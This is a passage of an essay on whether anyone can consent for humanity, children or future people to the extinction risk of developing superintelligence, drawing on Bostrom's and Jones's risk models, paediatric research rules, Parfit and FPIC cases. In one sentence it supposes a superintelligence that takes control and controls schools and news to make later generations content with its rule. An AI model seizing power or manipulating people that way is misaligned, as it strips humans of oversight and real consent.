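In Jones's model, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1% because the planner would be risking nearly everything for a small improvement. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a coefficient of 2, this puts the average American's well-being at 6 on a scale where the maximum is 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the remaining gain anyway, at Jones's discount rate.

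Longer lives raise the limit far more than money does. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, raises the limit to more than 25% even for a cautious planner. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units because both concern the chance of being alive. Developers therefore have a much stronger case if they promise cures than if they promise only cheaper goods and faster growth.

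Jones's planner closely resembles Harsanyi's chooser and hides some of the same conflicts. Poor people gain more from extra income, so in the model they would be more willing to gamble than rich people. A single risk limit for humanity would be too low for some people and too high for others. The planner also regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the limits.

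Using an earlier model, Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If that is right, a developer's willingness to share the danger is poor evidence that it is acceptable to everyone else.

Bostrom's 2026 paper goes beyond a choice between launching now and never. It allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, during which time people go on dying of other causes. In the simplest version, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and the best time to launch comes when it has dropped to

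*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, the formula favours a launch when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. At 10% a year the figure is 19%, and at 50% a year it is about 3%.

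Once the risk has fallen to 32%, another year of safety work would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of other causes before they could benefit. The initial danger affects how long it takes to reach 32% but not whether 32% is low enough. A population that cared only about its own expected years of life might accept a 32% risk, but people who care whether humanity survives would want to wait longer.

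More complex versions of the model add a preference for earlier benefits, changes in quality of life, and safety tests. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly. For many of the model's settings, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. If effective treatments for ageing arrived first, people could reasonably wait much longer. One forum commenter complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side case, although such treatments would save many of the same lives without superintelligence.

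The paper's main restriction is that it considers only the interests of people alive now. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that this perspective is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible and complex view. A critic objected that, by similar reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, and cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people can care less about future generations than about their own family and still refuse to risk humanity's existence for a longer life.

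The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised the objection that bears most directly on consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but Kulveit argued that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analyzing the trade-offs can help inform it. He argued that the same calculations could be useful for AI, regardless of who ought to decide.

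This is a fair reply, but it means that the model can't replace consent. A heart surgeon who has worked out that an operation will probably lengthen a patient's life still has to show the patient the figures and wait for an answer. Häggström anticipates the further defence that people who refuse are confused about what they really want and would agree if they thought clearly. He calls this a kind of paternalism, and rejects it when the pursuit of longer life may carry a 95% chance that everyone dies. Even at a much lower risk, a developer who made this argument would be using hypothetical consent to overrule people's actual refusals.

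### Different ideas of a good life

A developer could try to avoid paternalism by describing the imaginary choosers so fairly that nobody could object to them, but Wong doubts that this is possible for geoengineering. Rawls's contractors can ignore their personal values because they choose among goods that almost everyone wants, such as freedom, opportunities and income. Geoengineering could change the conditions in which people flourish, and perhaps what it means to be human. Choosing it therefore requires an idea of a good life and a good society, and reasonable people have incompatible ideas of both.

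Whether a hypothetical chooser would accept the risk from an AI that might end ageing and most human work depends on the chooser's values. A commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that many people, religious and otherwise, don't want biological immortality and find the society it would create repellent, in some cases almost as much as human extinction. They would count as harms some of what Bostrom treats as the benefits of success. A hypothetical chooser can't judge whether 1,400 years of life would be a blessing without taking a side in this disagreement.

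Nearly everyone wants to live, but that doesn't settle how much risk people would accept. Most people would probably refuse a 50% chance of extinction in return for slightly better entertainment, and we don't need a theory of the good life to predict that. But the serious arguments for launching soon and for waiting both appeal to survival. The parents of a dying child may want to launch soon so that the child lives, and the parents of a healthy child may want to wait for the same reason. Others care more about the survival of their community, or about the human species continuing in a form they recognise. Before imaginary choosers could agree on a level of risk, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each of these hopes.

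## Proxy consent for children and future people

About a quarter of the people alive today are under fifteen, and the youngest have no opinion about how much risk a longer life is worth. Their parents already consent to operations and vaccinations for them, so a defender of AI developers might look to parents for consent to AI as well. Parental consent wouldn't cover people born two hundred years from now, because their parents don't exist yet.

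A proxy can decide for someone else in two ways. Under substituted judgment, the proxy makes the choice the person would have made, based on the person's own values. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for the person. Substituted judgment would rule out a blood transfusion for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, even when the best-interests standard, at least as doctors usually apply it, would favour one.

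Substituted judgment fails for people who have never had settled values. In 1981 New York's highest court considered the case of John Storar, a 52-year-old man with terminal cancer who had always had the mental age of a toddler. His mother wanted doctors to stop his blood transfusions. The court declined to guess what he would have wanted if he had been competent, and repeated an expert's remark that this was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" A two-year-old will form values later, but those values will depend partly on decisions adults make now, including decisions about AI, so a proxy for a small child can only rely on the child's best interests.

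### Whether a parent may volunteer a child

In the 1970s, the American theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick disagreed about whether parents may consent to research that does not benefit their child. Both accepted that parents may consent to risky treatment for a sick child. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005) recounts the dispute.

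Ramsey held that no parent may enrol a child in such research. He argued that it requires the participant's own consent, which a child can't give, and that going ahead without it treats the child merely as a means to other people's ends. He also argued that parents have a duty to protect their child, and that volunteering the child for research is not part of that duty. Ramsey accepted that this rule could slow progress in children's medicine, and concluded that researchers would have to "sin bravely".

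McCormick thought parents could consent if the risk was minimal. He argued that everyone, including children, ought to help others when the burden is small, so a parent who agrees to a harmless blood test is choosing what the child ought to choose. In 1977, the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report replied to McCormick that adults would refuse to do many things they ought to do, and that respecting people means respecting those refusals. It also found Ramsey's ban too strict, because most research on children carries little risk.

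McCormick's argument defends only small favours. A developer cannot use it to justify exposing healthy children to a risk of death so that AI can cure sick ones. Even if the children ought to accept that risk, this would not entitle the developer to impose it without consent, just as a man's duty to give a kidney would not entitle anyone to take it without asking.

### The American rules for children

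The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the commission's recommendations, with some changes, in *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (1983). These rules, known as Subpart D, sort research on children into four tiers.

| Section | Risk to the child | Further conditions | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal | None specific to this tier | One parent |
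| 46.405 | More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal, without direct benefit | The experience resembles what the child's situation already involves, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Both parents |
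| 46.407 | Anything else | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the Secretary of HHS approves it after expert advice and public comment | Both parents |

Where the rules require both parents' permission, one parent's is enough if the other is dead, unavailable or has no legal responsibility for the child. Researchers must also seek the child's assent if the child is old enough to give it. HHS defines assent as affirmative agreement and warns against counting a failure to object. This standard for children is stricter than Cíbik's account of tacit consent, on which adults consent by not actively dissenting. A review board can allow research without the child's assent when it offers an important direct benefit that the child can't get elsewhere.

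In 2001 Maryland's highest court considered the limits of parental permission in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*. The institute, a children's research centre in Baltimore affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, was studying how cheaply landlords could make houses with lead paint reasonably safe. Almost all the city's private low-income housing contained such paint. The institute compared three levels of repair with two control groups, with 25 houses in each group, and tested the blood of young children who lived in them. In March 1993 dust samples showed "hot spots" of lead in the home of an infant, Ericka Grimes. The institute told her mother more than nine months later, after tests had found raised levels of lead in Ericka's blood.

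The trial courts threw out her case and another child's, ruling that researchers owed their subjects no legal duty of care. The higher court reversed those rulings and sent both cases back for trial. It also declared that a parent can't consent to a child taking part in "nontherapeutic" research that carries any risk to the child's health. After research universities protested, it explained that "any risk" meant risk beyond the minimal kind found in any endeavour.

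Schwartz (2002) points out in *The Kennedy Krieger Case* that the judges didn't need to rule on parental authority to decide the appeal, so their statement about it is a dictum, a remark without the force of precedent. Schwartz also thinks sorting research into therapeutic and nontherapeutic misled them. The children weren't ill, so nothing in the study was therapy, but those in repaired houses may well have benefited. The institute says most children's lead levels stayed constant or fell. In a later case, Maryland courts rejected the claims of White, another former subject. The trial judge held that White could not sue for misrepresentation because he was two and a half at the time and could not show that he had relied on anything the institute told his family.

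The best defence of the lead study was that the children would probably have lived with lead paint anyway. AI developers can make a similar argument about children who would otherwise live with disease, and it is reasonable within limits. In the lead study, that argument did not excuse the institute from telling Ericka's mother what it had found. The court also criticised the review board for suggesting that the researchers relabel the study as beneficial to the children so that it would face an easier test. An AI company that stresses cures when it defends a general-purpose product invites the suspicion that it is also seeking an easier test.

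### Which tier a gamble on AI could fall under

Subpart D covers only research that HHS conducts or funds, so it does not bind AI companies. If it did, it would rule out most of the justifications they might offer. A 10% chance of extinction is far above the minimal risk allowed under section 46.404, and also exceeds the minor increase over minimal risk allowed under section 46.406.

Section 46.405 sets no ceiling on risk, and under it the promised cures count in the developers' favour. For a five-year-old girl with a fatal brain tumour, a 10% risk of extinction may be worth taking if AI is likely to produce a cure in time. A healthy classmate has much less to gain. An American child of five has about a one in 700 chance of dying before fifteen. Even if AI prevented all those deaths, it would remove a risk about one-seventieth as large as the risk of extinction.

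The classmate will also grow old, and on Bostrom's forecasts a successful superintelligence could give her centuries of extra life, which might justify the risk. But the section also compares the risk with its alternatives, one of which is to wait. A ten-year delay would expose her to that one in 700 chance of dying before the cures arrive. If ten more years of safety work lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, that would improve her chance of survival by about seven times as much as the delay reduced it. Delay would give her grandparents a much greater risk of dying before the cures arrive, but a proxy for a child has to decide in that child's interest.

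Children in poor countries have more to fear from delay. Roughly one Nigerian child in ten dies before age five. But most of these deaths come from infections and birth complications that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so better clinics would save many of the same children without endangering anyone else.

The only remaining option is section 46.407, which demands expert review and public consultation. A government could hold both, and that would be a great improvement on letting companies decide for themselves, as they do now. But it could not get permission from both parents of every child on Earth. The parents of the girl with the tumour can accept the risk of a launch for her, but they have no authority to accept it for her classmate, who would also be exposed.

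### Gold from a balloon

Developers promise cures, wealth and leisure, and the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a reason to treat the cures differently from the rest. In a 1999 article she argued that we may often harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but generally not to give them a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't consist in avoiding harm. For example, it may be permissible to burn someone's arm to save their face from a fire, but it is much harder to defend burning their arm to make their face extremely attractive.

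MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes Shiffrin's main example. Wealthy wants to give away some money and can do it only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. One breaks Unlucky's arm. Unlucky keeps the brick and may be better off overall, yet Shiffrin thinks he can demand compensation, while a swimmer can't demand it from a rescuer who breaks her arm while saving her from drowning.

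The cases may differ only because the swimmer would obviously have agreed and Unlucky might not have, but Shiffrin replies that they would still differ if both were equally likely to agree. The handout also notes that a falling brick could have killed Unlucky, so people may be condemning that risk rather than the broken arm. If so, the example supports Shiffrin's principle less strongly but is more like the case of AI, where people object to the risk of death.

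On Shiffrin's view, pure benefits do little to justify endangering someone who hasn't agreed. For a child who already lives comfortably, these include greater wealth, better entertainment, and the answers to humanity's greatest questions, for which Aaronson would accept a 2% risk. Cures and extra income for a family that is going hungry do more to justify the danger. But the harm inflicted should still be smaller than the harm averted, and an early death is not a smaller harm than a late one. Developers would have to argue that the early death is unlikely enough to make up for that.

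Shiffrin's principle implies that every parent owes something for the harms that follow from having a child, because having a child exposes it to pain and eventual death without its consent, for the sake of a pure benefit. Many people will find this hard to accept, but Shiffrin accepts it and thinks it helps to explain child support. Parents also let their children ride horses for fun. These examples count against a strict ban on risking harm for a pure benefit. But they involve people who bring the child up and have to answer for its welfare, and a company selling a product has no such relationship with other people's children.

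### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't consent, object or appoint anyone to speak for them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) that it is harder than it looks to establish that whoever leaves them a dangerous world wrongs them. The wrong would be similar to a driver risking a crash without asking the passenger.

Parfit compares two nuclear disasters. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise living standards, and a similar disaster follows. The technician's victims would have been born even if he had checked the tank, but the policy's victims would not have been born under a safer policy, because over two centuries the choice changed who married whom and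 when they conceived their children. Parfit notes that even a small event can have this effect, as when a British miners' strike in 1974 closed down television an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

If the victims of an energy policy would never have existed without it, and their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. AI that transformed work and family life would presumably change who is born much faster than an energy policy would.

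Parfit also asks whether it matters that these people never consented. A surgeon may scar an unconscious patient's face to save the patient's sight, since it is enough to know that the operation is not worse for the patient. Nobody can consult future people either, so choosing the risky policy doesn't infringe their autonomy, and it isn't worse for them. Parfit finds two weak points in this defence. The patient gains eyesight in exchange for the scar, whereas it is unclear whether existing benefits a person. The community also could have chosen differently.

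To show why alternatives matter, Parfit imagines two fourteen-year-old girls who each have a child and give it a poor start in life. One knows she will soon become sterile, so she can have this child or none. The other could have waited and given a later child a better start, and we can criticise her for not waiting, even though her actual child is no worse off. AI developers are in the second girl's position because they could also wait.

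In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) discusses waiving a right, which is closer to consent. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* that his early years had been hard but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argues that if we said his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could reply that he waived it. People born into a world whose resources we had depleted might say the same, because they would not regret the choice that led to their existence. Parfit adds that we can't assume all of them would, so their rights may still provide some objection to that choice.

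Later people's contentment would not amount to consent after the fact, even if a developer treated it that way. People who are glad to be alive have not given permission for whatever caused them to exist. Someone whose parents met in a refugee camp, for example, has not consented to the war that displaced them. Later people's contentment could also be worthless as evidence, because a superintelligence that had taken control might run the schools and the news, and bring up generations who were happy to be ruled by it.

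Parfit denied that a wrong requires a victim, and thought the objection to the risky policy was just as strong as if the policy had been worse for someone. He compared two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year escape a disability. The other warns women to postpone conception, so that 1,000 children are born without the disability instead of 1,000 different children who would have had it. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the first makes any particular child better off. His *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) defends principles that count existence as a benefit. Under these principles, a better policy can benefit people more, even if they are different people.

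Others think the risky policy does have victims. Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, considers an account on which people harm someone if they stand in an appropriate relation to an injury he or she suffers, whether or not the victim would otherwise have existed. Shiffrin's view supports the same conclusion, because it treats radiation sickness as a harm and existence as at best a pure benefit. If either is right, future people can be wronged by a risk they never accepted, even if they are glad to be alive.

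### No one left, or people who live on in a ruined world

All this assumes there will be later people. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Further-loss views also count what the empty future would lack, such as happy lives or the completion of science. Parfit held a view of this kind, and thought the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

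People who never exist can't have a complaint that nobody asked for their consent. The fact that future generations have not consented to extinction is therefore a weak objection to AI, even if their absence would be a terrible loss. But extinction wrongs the people it kills, and some of them are not yet born. If a model released today caused a catastrophe in 2040, the dead would include twelve-year-olds who have not yet been conceived.

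Survival in a ruined or subjugated world is different, because its inhabitants exist and have to live with a choice they had no part in. If their lives are so bad that it would have been better never to have been born, the non-identity problem gives developers no defence. If their lives are hard but worth living, their complaint depends on something like Shiffrin's or Hanser's account of harm. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and their complaint is at least as serious as that of people who live under bad rulers, so it would be perverse to conclude that developers should prefer to risk extinction because it leaves fewer people to complain.

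### Trustees for the unborn

Someone might argue that because future people can't consent, the present generation should act as their trustee. The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss developed this idea in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), which argues that each generation holds the planet in trust and must pass on its range of options, its quality and fair access to it. A trustee's authority doesn't come from the beneficiaries, who may be infants or unborn grandchildren. English courts can agree to change a family trust on behalf of people not yet born, but under an Act of 1958 the change must benefit them, with one narrow exception.

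Trusteeship partly avoids the non-identity problem, because a trustee can owe a duty to whoever turns out to be a grandchild. Parfit would call this a new principle rather than a familiar one. In his example, a general can make his the winning side by changing sides when he is about to lose. A policy can likewise make "our descendants" better off by replacing them with different people. Still, we understand well enough what a trustee may not do. A trustee who staked a family's whole estate on one bet would be reckless even if the odds were good, and one who stood to profit personally from the bet would usually have to step aside. Frontier developers have this kind of financial interest.

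### Nuclear waste, Wales and the United Nations

In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected to US plans to bury nuclear waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, partly because future people could not consent to the risk. She proposed keeping the waste for about a century in facilities where people could monitor and retrieve it. Future people could then move the waste if they disagreed with the original choice, but they would also have to guard it, which supporters of burial consider unfair. Postponing superintelligence would similarly leave the decision open for people who are now children.

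The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the radiation standard for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, and in effect acted as a proxy for people in the very distant future. Its 2008 standard allowed people living nearby a yearly dose of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem after that. The agency's reasons for the higher limit included the difficulty of predicting anything over such a period. But a proxy who accepts nearly seven times the dose for later people needs a better reason than their distance in time. Parfit calculated that discounting the future at 5% a year makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

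The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner to look after the interests of future people. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they consider the long term and publishes recommendations. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another way to meet its objectives. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister cancelled it, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. It is hard to tell how much her opposition affected the decision.

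The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can't veto a project, fine anyone or give orders to a private company. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, whereas the rules of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) require more independence in one respect. When researchers enrol children in state care in studies that fall in the two riskiest HHS tiers and offer no direct benefit, each child must have an advocate with no connection to the research, the investigators or the organisation acting as guardian.

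The United Nations adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, alongside a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and commits governments to take their interests into account, including when managing the risks of new technologies. It is not legally binding, and it gives nobody standing to sue on behalf of future people or power to stop a dangerous project. The General Assembly will hold a high-level review of the declaration in the session that begins in 2028.

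A commissioner or UN envoy for future generations, if given a real veto, could refuse a dangerous AI project on behalf of people not yet born, but it is less clear that such an official could consent to one. Parents can accept a serious risk for a child only in the child's interest, and a stranger who represents the unborn should hardly have more freedom than a parent. The official could perhaps approve a project that reduced the danger later generations would otherwise inherit, but not one that risked their future to find cures for people alive today.

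## Free, prior and informed consent of communities

For centuries, governments and companies took indigenous peoples' land and dammed their rivers without asking them. International law now has a standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), under which an indigenous people decides through its own institutions on projects that affect it. FPIC is the most developed form of collective consent to risk. Campaigners have already invoked it against research on geoengineering, whose effects could be global, so a critic of AI might hope to extend it from one people to humanity.

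### What the words require

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) has two main legal sources. One is the Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted in 1989 as Convention 169. It binds the roughly two dozen countries that have ratified it, and requires their governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Article 15 requires this consultation before a government permits mining of minerals it owns beneath these peoples' land.

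The United Nations (2007) went further in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The declaration is not a treaty, but many courts have cited it.

| Article | What the state wants to do | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Move people off their land | Obtain consent and agree on fair compensation |
| 19 | Adopt laws or measures that may affect them | Consult in good faith in order to obtain consent |
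| 29(2) | Allow hazardous materials on their land | Ensure that nobody stores or dumps them there without consent |
| 32(2) | Approve projects affecting their land or resources | Consult in good faith in order to obtain consent |

Articles 10 and 29 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples require consent, while Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult with the aim of obtaining it and leave open what happens if the people refuse.

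The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains what makes consent free, prior and informed. Consent is free if nobody has intimidated or manipulated the people, and they choose who represents them and how the consultation runs. It is prior if the process starts while the project is still being designed, before anyone approves it, and leaves the people time to decide in their own way. It is informed if they receive accurate information in a language they understand, including the project's purpose, its possible harms and whether it could be reversed.

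Consent must be stated explicitly, usually in a signed document. It must cover each phase of the project and remain open to review. The community may also respond with a different proposal, which partly answers Hansson's objection that medical consent offers people only a ready-made plan.

Under free, prior and informed consent, silence never counts as agreement. The UN experts treat the choice of peoples in voluntary isolation to avoid contact as a possible sign of refusal. Under Cíbik's definition of tacit consent, the same peoples would be consenting, because they do not actively dissent.

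The right to FPIC belongs to the people as a whole, and no single member can exercise it. It therefore protects a community from outsiders much more than it protects a dissenter within the community. A villager who opposes a mine that the village has accepted is in the same position as any outvoted citizen.

### Veto or consultation

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, partly because they feared it would give indigenous peoples a veto over national decisions. All four later endorsed it. On a weaker reading of its consent requirement, a state must consult indigenous peoples in good faith but may go ahead even if they refuse.

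The leading case on this dispute concerns the Saramaka of Suriname, whose ancestors escaped from slavery on the country's plantations. Between 1997 and 2004 the government granted at least four logging concessions and some mining concessions on their territory. A district commissioner told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that officials consulted the Saramaka only where there were sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. The loggers' badly built bridges blocked creeks that people relied on for drinking water and fish.

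In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the Saramaka have a communal right to their territory. The state may restrict that right by law for a legitimate purpose, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and does not endanger the Saramaka's survival as a people. Before granting a concession, the state must secure their effective participation, guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the effects. For most projects, participation means early consultation aimed at agreement. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, the state must also obtain the Saramaka's consent.

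Whether free, prior and informed consent amounts to a veto depends on how severely a project could affect the community. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not set a precise threshold. In its original judgment, it referred to a "profound impact" on rights to a large part of the territory. In a 2008 ruling interpreting that judgment, it required consent for large projects that "could affect the integrity" of the land and resources, which seems to be a lower threshold.

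The UN Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing over the word "veto" detracts from free, prior and informed consent, but it treats refusal as more than advice. A state that proceeds without consent must prove that its reasons are good enough. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a government may override a refusal only for a compelling public purpose, after proper consultation, and without substantially depriving later generations of the benefit of their land. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on indigenous rights, adds that private profit is not a valid public purpose. A frontier developer held to this standard would have to justify its project by its benefits to the public, not by its own revenue.

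Consultation can become a formality when communities have no power to refuse. Cooper, in *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, gives the example of the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite objections and harmed reindeer herding by the Saami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. The turbines were already running in 2021, when Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for Storheia and a neighbouring wind farm violated the herders' right to their culture.

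### The balloon at Kiruna

In the same year, some Saami stopped a project before it began. Harvard researchers were planning SCoPEx, an experiment that would release a small quantity of reflective particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, to study cooling the planet by dimming sunlight. They wanted to test the balloon's equipment first, in a June 2021 flight from a space centre near Kiruna, in the Swedish part of the Saami homeland. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory in charge, said that this flight would carry no particles and that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019.

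The researchers asked an advisory committee set up by Harvard for its approval and promised not to fly without it, but nobody asked the Saami. According to *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), the Saami Council, which brings together Saami organisations from four countries, learned of the flight from campaigners. On 24 February 2021 the Council sent the committee, the Swedish Space Corporation and the Swedish government its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, objecting that the technology risked catastrophe and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society.

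The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight on 31 March. Campaigners credited pressure from the Saami and environmentalists (Goering 2021). The corporation cited the division among scientists, according to The Jakarta Post's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Harvard's committee had recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there. Work on the experiment stopped, and its leader, Frank Keutsch, abandoned it in March 2024. Harvard's Shaw and Stock gave no reason in *An Update on SCoPEx*, so it is unclear how much the Saami's refusal influenced the final decision.

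Some campaigners said that the planned flight violated the Saami's right to FPIC. This claim is doubtful if only local effects count, since the UN experts require consent for projects with a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land. The Saami Council concedes in *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* that even the later release of particles might have had little or no effect on the surroundings. But the experts also hold that a people's own view is the starting point for deciding whether a project affects it. This is a good argument that Harvard should at least have asked the Saami.

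The council objected mainly to solar geoengineering itself, wherever it took place. It saw the test as a step towards making the technology respectable, and it believes that people should live as part of nature and not try to control the sky. Its February letter demanded a full global consensus before such research went ahead. A community can use FPIC to block a balloon test at Kiruna, but FPIC includes no procedure for obtaining the world's agreement.

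In a comparable Australian project, by contrast, researchers testing a way to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef asked the local Indigenous organisation for consent first, received it, and took one of the organisation's observers along.

### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project supported by the Gates Foundation, also asked communities for their consent first. It aims to fight malaria with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. Such a change can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

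Individual consent doesn't work for releasing mosquitoes, because the insects fly from one house to the next. Researchers can ask a householder's permission to collect insects in a bedroom, but they can't release mosquitoes only for the households that agree. Target Malaria therefore sought the community's agreement to the release instead of each resident's consent. It reports that the communities at its field sites agreed, and that the national biosafety and environmental agencies responded favourably in July 2025. A health research ethics committee also approved.

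On 11 August 2025 the researchers released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). These mosquitoes fathered almost only sons but carried no gene drive. A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry halted all the project's activities and announced that the remaining samples would be destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, adds that insecticide was used against the released males and that the halt disrupted similar work in Uganda. The government cited a lack of public support, after what Kupferschmidt calls a disinformation campaign.

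In this case, the village of Souroukoudingan had agreed to the project, but the state rejected it. FPIC gives a people some protection against a project it has refused, but no right to a project it wants. The government's claim to speak for the public was weak, since it had come to power in a military coup. Still, whether the village's agreement was enough depends on how far the mosquitoes' effects reach. Without a gene drive, the modification should fade from the mosquito population, so the village could plausibly speak for most of the people affected. A gene drive could spread to villages and countries that nobody had asked, and Souroukoudingan could not consent for them.

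### "Sought or obtained" and "ideally"

Governments that are parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity discussed gene drives in Egypt in November 2018. Campaigners wanted a moratorium on releases, but several African governments opposed it. The parties, which decide by consensus, agreed on conditions instead. Governments should consider a release, even for research, only after assessing the risks in that case and taking measures to limit them. Where appropriate, the consent or "approval and involvement" of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities should also be "sought or obtained".

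The decision extends the idea of FPIC to local communities, such as ordinary villages, that the declaration doesn't count as indigenous peoples. But the word "sought" weakens the decision, because a government could claim to have complied even if it asked, was refused and went ahead. The decision also leaves each government to apply the conditions under its own laws, although a gene drive would not stop at a border. In November 2026 the explainer *Malaria control* still presented control over the technology's risks and rules in Africa as an open question.

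The Oxford Principles for geoengineering, which Steve Rayner and other British academics drew up in 2009, are weaker still. Under the wording Wong quotes, researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain" their prior informed consent. Wong thinks this wording presents explicit consent as the best option without discussing other models. It also makes consent optional in practice, because researchers who can't get everyone's consent to geoengineering can still go ahead. By contrast, a state that can't get a people's consent to store hazardous waste on their land has to put the waste elsewhere.

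Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer initially proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had replaced it with decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights, which avoids giving each person a veto.

### Whether humanity could give or refuse FPIC

Free, prior and informed consent depends on a people having its own way of making decisions. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, clans hold the land, and if one clan tried to sell its share, the others could object. Humanity as a whole has no similar way of making decisions. The UN General Assembly represents governments, many of which do not answer to their citizens.

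Free, prior and informed consent governs dealings between a people and outsiders. AI developers are part of humanity, but a few AI companies have much the same relationship to everyone else as a logging company has to a village. Like the logging company, they know more about the project than the people it endangers, expect to profit from it, and choose when to begin.

A more serious problem is that FPIC assumes outsiders can leave a place alone. If the Saramaka refuse a mine, the company can dig somewhere else, and their creeks stay clean. The Saami could keep a balloon out of Kiruna, but not the effects of particles released on a large scale elsewhere. An indigenous people that refused a data centre on its land might protect its water supply, but the company could train the same model in another country, and the people would face the same risk of extinction.

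Humanity also has only a partial claim to FPIC. The UN experts base the right on self-determination and on the need to repair the damage colonisers did by taking indigenous land. The UN's human rights covenants grant self-determination to all peoples, so Brazilians and Belgians can claim it too. But AI companies have not dispossessed humanity. The history of dispossession helps justify letting a few thousand indigenous people stop a project that most of their country wants, which would otherwise look like rule by a minority.

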